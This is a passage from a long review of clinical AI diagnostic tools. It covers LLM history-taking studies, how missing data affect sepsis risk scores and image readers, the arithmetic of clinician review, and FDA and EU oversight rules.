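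GPT-6 Luna recovered only 9 of its 36.5 lost points, and DeepSeek only 4 of 25. Ravenda and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to evidence that GLM also failed to obtain. This is plausible, since the complete cases include biopsies and other late tests that can nearly establish the diagnosis. But the models may also find it harder to use facts scattered over dozens of turns than facts set out in a file. Giving the models GLM's findings as an ordinary case summary would show how much each explanation contributes.

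More questions did not mean better diagnoses. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 both used nearly all of their 50 turns, but their accuracy differed by 22 points. For most models, encounters that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than successful ones.

### Does the missing fact cause the error?

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 LLMs on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case has three rounds, covering the first clinic visit, the first week in hospital, and planning for long-term treatment. In every round the model requests information one item at a time, then gives a diagnosis, the alternatives and a treatment plan. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%.

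Models that obtained a larger share of the available information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. The abstract describes this as a correlation with diagnostic accuracy, but the results section gives it for the overall score, which also covers alternatives and treatment. Squaring 0.69 gives 0.48, so differences in information gathering statistically account for about half of the variation in scores between models. These differences may not cause the variation, because a more capable model will probably both request more information and interpret it better.

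The models requested less of the available information in the last round of each case. They obtained 57% in each of the first two rounds but 26% in the last, when the genetic results needed to choose a treatment became available. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that long conversations make it harder for LLMs to keep track of the information they have gathered.

Early mistakes often persisted. Of the 323 diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round, 66% were still wrong or incomplete in the last. This is partly because the marking became stricter as the cases progressed. About half of the diagnoses that were correct in the first round no longer earned full marks in the last, mostly because the model named the right disease without the exact subtype. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight first-round errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of its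 14.

Testing whether missing facts cause wrong diagnoses requires supplying those facts and seeing what changes. Ling (2026) did this in *From Hindsight to Foresight* with 181 cases that the model had already solved from the full record, so a lack of medical knowledge was unlikely to explain its failures. Ling identifies that model as DeepSeek V3.2 in the appendix but as GPT-5.5 in the main text.

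In one condition, the model requested information one item at a time. In the other, it first read the whole case except the diagnosis and ranked the facts by usefulness. A fresh run of the model then diagnosed the patient using only the top-ranked facts.

| Number of requests or facts | Model asks as it goes | Model picks facts after reading the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 33.1% | 73.5% |
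| 6 | 42.0% | 75.7% |
| 12 | 52.5% | 77.3% |

Some of the gap arose because three requests produced only about two new facts on average. The other requests repeated earlier ones or matched nothing in the record. When Ling gave both conditions the same number of facts, the gap after three requests narrowed from 40 points to 30. Offering the model a menu of possible requests didn't help, so the main problem was which facts it requested, not how it worded the requests. In 65% of cases, six requests did not obtain the fact the model later ranked as most useful.

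Ling then added that top-ranked fact to cases the model had got wrong. In a set of 33 cases, this corrected the diagnosis 39 percentage points more often than adding a different fact from the same case. This is good evidence that many of the errors happened because the model lacked that fact.

The 40-point gap still overstates how much the model could have gained by asking better questions. A doctor may order ten reasonable tests and get nine normal results, with no way of knowing beforehand which nine to skip. No clinicians worked through the same cases, so it is unclear how much of the gap a skilled questioner could have closed.

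### AMIE with urgent-care patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE at taking histories from real patients. The study included 100 adults at a Boston primary care practice, who had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about the problem, checked its summary with the patient and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received the transcript and a summary. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest.

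A supervising doctor watched all 100 conversations live and could stop any of them for risk of harm, serious distress or a request from the patient. None needed stopping. Supervisors spoke up on three occasions: to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's error in describing a past operation as upcoming.

None of the 100 conversations was stopped, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out rare problems. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The patients were also a lower-risk group than the public. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Participants needed a computer and were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients.

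Three doctors reviewed the charts of 98 patients eight weeks later to establish each final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities had included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 90% of the patients. It was in the top three for 75% and first for 56%.

The reference standard was weak for 52 of the 98 patients, because no test had confirmed the diagnosis and the chart recorded a clinician's judgement. The reviewers didn't see AMIE's output, but the treating clinicians had received its list before the visit. If the list influenced what they wrote, some of the agreement between AMIE and the chart is circular. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these 52 patients than for the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not significant.

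Other doctors, who didn't know the source of each list, found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians'. They rated the clinicians' treatment plans as more practical and better value. The clinicians could examine the patient, read the health record, hear the patient's voice and read AMIE's transcript, whereas AMIE had only what the patient typed. That makes AMIE's result more impressive. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether using AMIE left patients better off.

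AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount over the conversation whether its final list of diagnoses was right or wrong. A tool can therefore become more certain without becoming more accurate, which is a problem for any method that chooses questions by information gain.

### A randomised trial in two Chinese hospitals

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot called PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist as a control group. The trial involved 111 specialists. PreA, which runs on a small OpenAI model, asked questions for about three and a half minutes and wrote a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

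Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for the control group, a reduction of 28.7%. Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Specialists rated the PreA report's value for coordinating care at 3.69 out of 5, and the control group's report at 1.73. But the control group's report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any history would have scored better. Staff help made no difference to the main outcomes, which suggests that most of these patients could use the chatbot alone.

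Those outcomes did not include diagnostic accuracy. Tao and colleagues later compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes and found that the diagnoses agreed for 66.7% of patients. They rarely disagreed outright, but the notes for more than a quarter of patients contained no diagnosis. The specialists had also read PreA's report first, for an average of 15 seconds, so their diagnoses were not an independent check. The trial shows that an LLM can save time by taking a history, but it does not show that the LLM collects the most important facts.

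### When the public asks the questions

AMIE and PreA lead the conversation, but with an ordinary chatbot the patient has to decide what to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and to choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home.

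| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Below 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Below 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure. Participants often didn't tell the model details that were in their scenario. In other conversations the model named a relevant condition, but the participant didn't include it in their answer.

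The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions before answering. The participants were acting out a written scenario, and people who are ill may describe their own symptoms better, or worse if frightened or in pain. AMIE's 90% is not directly comparable because it describes the list AMIE produced, not what patients understood from it.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLM-simulated patients, and those conversations did not predict the problems real people had. MedClarify and Hx2Dx rely on simulated patients, so their accuracy figures may overstate how accurate a chatbot would be when people use it on their own.

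## Missing data in risk scores and image readers

Most risk scores and image readers can't ask a patient for a missing fact, as a chatbot can. A risk score recalculates every few minutes from whatever staff have entered in the record, and an image reader works from whatever picture the camera produced. Both need a built-in rule for handling missing data, and whether that rule works depends on why the data are missing.

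### Why a value is missing

The statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three kinds, which Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021) summarise in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*. The examples here use lactate, which builds up in the blood when a patient is seriously ill.

| Kind | What the chance of a gap depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the patient | A technician drops the blood tube |
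| Missing at random | Only data in the record | The hospital measures lactate in everyone with a fever, and the record contains the temperature |
| Missing not at random | The unseen value itself, even after allowing for everything in the record | The doctor skips the test because the patient looks well, and nobody records how the patient looked |

Singh and colleagues note that researchers generally assign gaps in hospital records to the last category, the hardest to repair. Suppose 20 of a ward's 100 patients look ill and have an average lactate of 4, while the other 80 look well and average 1. Doctors usually regard a value above about 2 as raised. They test 18 of the patients who look ill and 8 of those who look well, and the 26 results average 3.1. Software that fills the gaps with this average records a raised lactate for the 74 untested patients, whose true average is 1.1.

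### A test order as a sign of worry

Doctors mostly order tests when they expect to find something abnormal, as *Testing bias in clinical databases* points out, so sicker patients have fuller records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients with severe illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones. A researcher who keeps only complete records will therefore end up with an unusually sick group.

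A doctor's order for a test can be more informative than the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's survival. In a further comparison of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did for 118. Hospitals collect most routine samples early in the morning, before the ward round, so a sample taken at another time often means that someone was worried about the patient.

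*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* uses the term "clinician-initiated" for data that exist because a clinician decided to do something. A risk score trained on such data can reach high measured accuracy by repeating what the doctor already suspects. Its accuracy then depends on local ordering habits. In this invented example, two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, including 40 with sepsis.

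| | Hospital A tests when a doctor is worried | Hospital B tests half of all arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a lactate order | 100 | 500 |
| Of these, patients with sepsis | 30 (30%) | 35 (7%) |
| Patients without an order | 900 | 500 |
| Of these, patients with sepsis | 10 (1.1%) | 5 (1%) |

A score trained at Hospital A assigns a 30% risk of sepsis to patients with a lactate order. At Hospital B the true risk for such patients is 7%, so the score overstates it more than fourfold for half the patients there. Ordering also varies for reasons unrelated to illness. *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments*, a study of US data, found that testing differed by demographic group and insurance.

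### What the software does with a gap

The simplest rule is to insert a default value. When the hospital group Mass General Brigham set up the newer version of Epic's sepsis model, the software treated a blank oxygen field as room air (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). That will be right for most patients. But if a nurse has started oxygen and not yet recorded it, an oxygen level that would be worrying in a patient on supplemental oxygen will look normal.

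Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate, which may be the average, as in the lactate example, or a prediction from the patient's other results. Multiple imputation makes several predictions, and the spread between them reflects the uncertainty. These methods work best when the recorded data explain why the value is missing, and they can't recover a doctor's unrecorded impression. They may also leave signs of the doctor's suspicion in the data. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that fills gaps among 39 blood measurements, but the prediction software could still partly detect which tests doctors had ordered.

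A missing-value flag is an extra input that records whether each measurement exists. Singh and colleagues tested flags on 48,336 intensive care records. They measured performance with the AUROC, the chance that software scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). When the software judged whole hospital stays, flags improved the AUROC by 1.2% to 7.7%, depending on the outcome. The flags helped even at a hospital that had supplied no training data.

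The benefit disappeared when the software had to predict sepsis hour by hour, as it would on a ward. With flags, the model detected sepsis earlier but raised more false alarms, and its AUROC was slightly lower than without them. In a 2019 competition that used the same sepsis data, programs scored much lower at a hospital whose data the entrants had never seen. The drop was larger for programs with elaborate missingness features than for those with simple flags or none.

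Some software accepts missing values directly. Epic's newer model consists of many small decision trees, each a series of splits such as "is lactate above 2?". In models of this type, training usually determines which branch a patient with no result follows. A missing result can therefore raise or lower the score, much as it would if the model had a separate input marking the result as missing.

Software can also withhold its output when an essential input is missing. This avoids a misleading answer but leaves some patients without one.

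### The original Epic Sepsis Model

In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used health record software from Epic Systems. Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018 and adopted by hundreds of hospitals, scores each patient from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly and whom an alert could therefore have helped.

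The two AUROCs measure different things. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from a University of Michigan research institute, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after the clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

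Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the score's accuracy depended on doctors having already acted. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020 and moved the cut-off time for the scores progressively earlier, as far back as the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

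| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays. The positive predictive value for patients flagged before the doctors acted was 5%, so these patients were no more likely than average to develop sepsis.

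Records also contain less information earlier in a stay, which could explain part of the drop. The median number of clinical orders was 22 when doctors first acted and 79 when patients met the sepsis criteria. To separate this effect from that of learned suspicion, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier, sparser data can therefore explain about 0.09 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much doctors' suspicions had raised its AUROC.

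An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals with different workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes. Dutta and colleagues cite one such study, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after an alert based on the model came into use. They warn that the study selected patients through billing codes and that greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases. An alert that comes after a doctor already suspects sepsis could still help by speeding up treatment, but it wouldn't detect sepsis earlier than the doctor did.

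Later tests elsewhere found similar accuracy for the model. TechTarget reports that a review of external validations of Epic's tools up to August 2025 found a mean AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses.

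### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Epic's own tests gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the locally retrained version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They set each system's alert threshold so that the software caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

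| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version outperformed the original at every site. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same encounters. The new version's AUROC fell by at most three points when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted, so it depends much less on clinicians' suspicions. Even after local retraining, scores weren't interchangeable between sites. The alert threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a score of 30 would trigger an alert only at Michigan.

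Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't back, because those scores vary too much. Patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count had no usable score, so the researchers excluded them. The bottom row of the table accounts for them by multiplying the 60% by the share of cases that remained. At Michigan, the software gave a usable warning for 42% of all sepsis cases. The excluded patients may not have lost much without a warning, since doctors had probably suspected an infection in many of them by then.

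The reference standard was also incomplete. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, they classed the patient as not having it, and a correct alert became a false alarm. The software was live during the study, so its alerts may have prompted some of the orders that defined sepsis. The researchers found no rise in sepsis rates after its introduction, which suggests that this effect was small.

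Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. In 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, the locally trained model's AUROC was 0.89. But 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, of whom only 0.3% had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The 2021 Michigan study covered only hospitalised patients, so some of the apparent improvement from 0.63 to 0.89 comes from including people who were easy to classify.

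The AUROC also fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order. But they report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, and counting only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference. In the lactate analysis, the average precision of the alerts rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That would make sense if the analysis kept only patients who eventually had a lactate test, who are sicker as a group and harder to tell apart. The AUROC is therefore more likely to have fallen because the patients changed than because the scores lost information about clinicians' suspicion.

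A hospital that doesn't retrain the model may get worse results. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the standard version on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. It was 0.62 when they checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often mute alerts for a period after each one to spare their staff. Doing so for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, and it means an early false alert can block a later correct one. Mass General Brigham's retrained model reached 0.84 in a similar eight-hour test, although differences in method and patients may explain part of the gap.

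Even a correct alert may come too late. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation*, the median time between the alert and the patient meeting the sepsis criteria ranged from 1.9 hours at Emory to 10.3 hours in Oregon. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians said when they would start antibiotics in eight real cases. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the same type of criteria. If this holds for other patients, an alert two hours before the criteria are met would often reach a doctor who already wanted to treat.

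### Photographs that the software won't grade

The drawback of refusing to produce an output is easier to see in eye screening. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of Google's software in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses photographed the retinas of people with diabetes, and the software checked the photographs for damage caused by the disease.

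In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Google had set a strict quality standard to avoid wrong results, but most of the clinics couldn't darken a room, and pupils stay small in bright light. Patients without a grade had to see a specialist on another day. This frustrated nurses, who sometimes thought the eye in a rejected photograph looked healthy.

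If such software detected 90% of the disease in gradable photographs but could not grade the photographs of 21% of patients, it would detect about 71% of all disease on the day. This assumes that disease is equally common in patients with and without gradable photographs, which may not be true. Cataracts also blur photographs and are more common in older people and people with diabetes, so patients whose photographs cannot be graded may need a specialist more than most. Newer cameras and software may reject fewer images than those in the 2020 study, but a clinic would still need to know how many patients with rejected images reach the specialist.

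### Scans without a comparison or a question

Software that receives only today's X-ray can't tell whether a spot on the lung is new, even if the image is sharp. A spot that hasn't changed in ten years is usually harmless, while one that wasn't there last year could be cancer.

Some early report-writing software made up comparisons with earlier scans it didn't have. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, traced this to the training data. Radiologists often write that a finding is unchanged or has grown, and the software learned to produce these phrases. Removing them from the training reports reduced the false comparisons, but the software still had no earlier scan to compare against.

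Microsoft's MAIRA-2 (2024) instead takes the previous X-ray and report as inputs, along with the doctor's reason for requesting the scan. Its developers found that the extra inputs improved the reports and reduced invented findings. A hospital can expect that benefit only for patients with an earlier scan on file, which excludes many new patients and those scanned elsewhere.

Radiologists also use the reason for a scan, but giving it to software creates the same problem as in the sepsis score. A request containing "pneumonia?" reveals the doctor's suspicion, and a model trained on such requests could learn to repeat it. Testing the software on the same images with the reason removed, or with a misleading one, would show how much its output depends on the request.

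## How clinician review is meant to catch errors, and what the law assumes

Missing information can cause errors in every kind of diagnostic tool, and hospitals count on clinicians to catch those errors before they affect care. How many clinicians catch depends partly on when they see the AI's output and what else they know about the patient.

### Four ways to arrange a review

Suppose an AI diagnoses pneumonia in a drowsy 82-year-old who actually has a urinary infection. A hospital could give a doctor the chance to catch the mistake in any of these ways:

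- The doctor decides first. She examines the patient, writes down a diagnosis and only then sees the AI's answer. A disagreement gives her a reason to look again, although she may still give up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. This arrangement usually takes the most time.
- The doctor sees the AI's answer from the start. This can save time, but a doctor who reads "pneumonia" before meeting the patient may ask about a cough and never ask about pain on passing urine.
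- The doctor signs off the AI's work. The AI drafts a note with a diagnosis, and the doctor edits and approves it. Approving may take one click, while rewriting takes minutes. If the AI never considered a urinary infection, the draft contains no sentence about it for the doctor to correct.
- The doctor sees only flagged patients. The software picks them out because their risk score is high or because its confidence in the diagnosis is low. Nobody checks its output for the others.

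Hospitals can combine these arrangements. In the Boston study of AMIE, clinicians received the chatbot's list before the appointment, and another doctor watched every conversation live as a safety measure. Few clinics could spare a doctor to do this in everyday care.

If clinicians review only flagged patients, they won't catch the cases the software misses. At the University of Michigan, the original Epic sepsis model raised no alert for 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, so doctors had to recognise sepsis in those patients without the software's help.

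### How many errors remain after review

A short formula gives the share of patients who still have a wrong diagnosis after review:

error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and f is the share of its right answers that the clinician overturns. The first term counts the AI's errors that the clinician doesn't correct, and the second counts errors that the clinician introduces. An error counts as corrected only if the final diagnosis is right. For example, if a patient has a urinary infection and the AI diagnoses pneumonia, a doctor who changes the diagnosis to a drug side effect has noticed the error but not corrected it.

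Suppose an AI misdiagnoses 10% of 1,000 patients, and doctors correct 60% of its errors but overturn 5% of its right answers. They correct 60 of the 100 errors, leaving 40, and overturn 45 of the 900 right answers, so 85 patients end up with a wrong diagnosis. Although the doctors correct most of the AI's errors, the error rate falls only from 10% to 8.5%.

Now suppose the AI is wrong for 30% of 1,000 patients and doctors correct only 30% of its errors. They leave 210 errors and add 35, making 245 in total (24.5%). All these rates are invented to show the arithmetic, but researchers can measure them by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

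Review helps only if the error rate afterwards is lower than the AI's own:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f < e

Subtracting e from both sides and rearranging gives

ec > (1 − e)f

In other words, doctors must correct more errors than they introduce. If they overturn 5% of right answers, they have to correct at least this share of errors to break even:

| AI's error rate | Share of errors doctors must correct |
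|---|---|
| 30% | 12% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 4% | More than 100%, so review can't help |

A more accurate AI therefore needs a better reviewer. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people trust accurate systems more, and that people with more trust detect fewer failures. If so, c falls as the AI improves, although the table shows that it needs to rise.

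The table treats all errors as equally harmful. With a 4% error rate, doctors who corrected half the errors would fix 20 diagnoses per 1,000 patients and introduce 48 new errors. That would still be worthwhile if correcting an error prevented more than 2.4 times the harm that a new error caused, as it might if the corrected errors were missed heart attacks and the new ones led only to an extra blood test.

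The same arithmetic applies when doctors see only flagged patients. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 patients and flags 200 patients for a doctor, including 60 of those it got wrong. At the original rates, the doctor corrects 36 errors and overturns 7 right answers, which leaves 71 errors. That is fewer than the 85 left after reviewing everyone, because the doctor had fewer right answers to overturn.

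This depends on the AI flagging the right patients. If its confidence stays high when data are missing, the 200 flagged patients may include only 20 of the errors, no more than a random selection would. The doctor then corrects 12 errors and overturns 9 right answers. That leaves 97 errors, almost as many as before the review, even though the doctor was just as careful.

### When the reviewer has the same gaps

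Missing information raises the AI's error rate and can also lower the share of errors that doctors correct. Suppose again that among patients who look like the 82-year-old at triage, 40% have pneumonia, 35% have a urinary infection and 25% are reacting to their tablets. An AI that answers "pneumonia" every time is wrong for 60% of them.

A doctor who has only the triage record can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. Changing every answer to "urinary infection" would correct the answer for 35% of patients and make a correct answer wrong for 40%. Changing a random half would correct 17.5% and make 20% wrong. Changing answers always introduces more errors than it corrects, however carefully the doctor reads the record.

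The AI in this example made the best possible use of the record. A real AI may overlook an abnormal result or misread a drug name. A doctor can catch those mistakes by reading the same record, but can't find information there that nobody collected.

Shared gaps also make the doctor more likely to be wrong about the same patients as the AI. Suppose doctors working alone misdiagnose 30% of patients with thin records. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would correctly diagnose 70% of the patients it got wrong. But if a missing fact misled both, the doctors might correctly diagnose only 20% of those patients. They would then have little chance of correcting the AI, even without any pressure to agree with it.

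A doctor who examines the patient can gather independent evidence by pressing on the abdomen, phoning the daughter about the new tablets and sending a urine sample for testing. The table is based on the assumptions that this evidence restores the share of errors she corrects to 60%, and that she overturns 5% of right answers throughout.

| Information available | AI's error rate | Errors corrected | Error after review |
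|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 10% | 60% | 8.5% |
| Thin record, doctor reads the same record | 30% | 30% | 24.5% |
| Thin record, doctor also examines the patient | 30% | 60% | 15.5% |

Doctors who read only a thin record still lower the error rate by 5.5 points, more than the 1.5 points gained on complete records, because there are more errors to find. But nearly a quarter of patients with thin records are misdiagnosed even after this review. If 30% of a hospital's patients have thin records, its overall error rate after review is 13.3% when doctors only read the record and 10.6% when they also examine those patients. A hospital that tested the arrangement on complete records would expect an error rate of 8.5%.

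### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless the software qualifies for an exemption. Congress created the exemption for clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. Exempt software must meet four conditions:

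1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

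The agency revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't legally binding, but developers can use it to see which products the agency intends to regulate.

| Software | How the FDA treats it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finds abnormalities in a scan | Device | It analyses a medical image |
| Raises a sepsis alarm | Device | It gives a specific, urgent warning |
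| Recommends a diagnosis to a patient | Device | The user isn't a health professional |
| Gives a doctor a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Can avoid device rules | The doctor can review the basis and has time to do so |

Many LLM tools for doctors would belong in the bottom row. Exempt software can be sold without prior FDA review, so the doctor's review takes the place of the regulator's. The January revision lets more products reach the market this way, according to *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a note by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte.

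#### One diagnosis instead of a list

The FDA's 2022 guidance allowed exempt software to offer only a list of options, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that normally lists several diagnoses but gives one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A doctor should then review, revise and finalise the output.

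The software has to estimate whether the alternatives are improbable, and an incomplete record makes that estimate unreliable. In the pancreatitis case from ClinDet-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro ruled out severe disease although four of the eight necessary values were missing. A doctor told only "not severe" would have less reason to look for those values than one told that the disease might or might not be severe.

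#### Time to review

The FDA does not exempt software intended for urgent decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The agency adds that automation bias increases under time pressure, and cites a 2004 aeronautics conference paper on decision support. It describes two kinds of error: following wrong advice, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

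Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency used to count under the third condition and now counts only under the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach hasn't changed and notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

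The FDA's examples give some idea of which software can avoid device rules. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease can avoid them, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours can't. Software that recommends care for chronic back pain can also avoid them, unless it covers acute pain after an injury as well. An LLM that lists diagnoses for emergency patients might or might not avoid them, because only some of those patients can wait for hours.

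The agency considers the developer's intended use. In several examples of exempt software, it assumes that the clinician has enough time and training to understand the evidence behind the recommendation. A doctor with a full waiting room may lack the time or patience to do this, and the software's exempt status alone would not show that.

### What developers disclose about their data

To satisfy the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians the following:

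- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- how it produces recommendations, and which data the developer used to build and test it
- the results of clinical validation studies, including groups of patients for whom performance varies or remains untested
- anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the current patient's data.

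The description of the data should let doctors judge whether the test patients resemble their own. The FDA's example of a failure is software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and published a summary of its performance, but didn't disclose whether the training and test data were independent, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity. Doctors also couldn't see exactly which inputs the software used or which most influenced its advice. The agency would therefore regulate it as a device.

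The recommendation to report missing inputs could help. In the pancreatitis case, a doctor told that four blood results were missing could have ordered them. In the FDA's example of exempt software for kidney failure, the output shows whether any expected information was missing from the record.

Such a warning is much harder to give for facts missing from a free-text note. The FDA also doesn't specifically recommend publishing a tool's accuracy for each kind of missing data, so a doctor may be told that a blood result is missing but not how much less accurate the tool is without it.

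An LLM's explanation may not solve the problem either, because a doctor can follow every step of a fluent argument without noticing that it omits the deciding fact. The FDA lets developers enable independent review in other ways, and it notes that some developers may need to test whether their approach works for users. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors that users must catch.

### Human oversight in the EU

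The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), these include most medical devices that use AI, because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess them. Both laws apply to these devices.

The text of the oversight rule appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must supply it in a way that enables the people in charge to:

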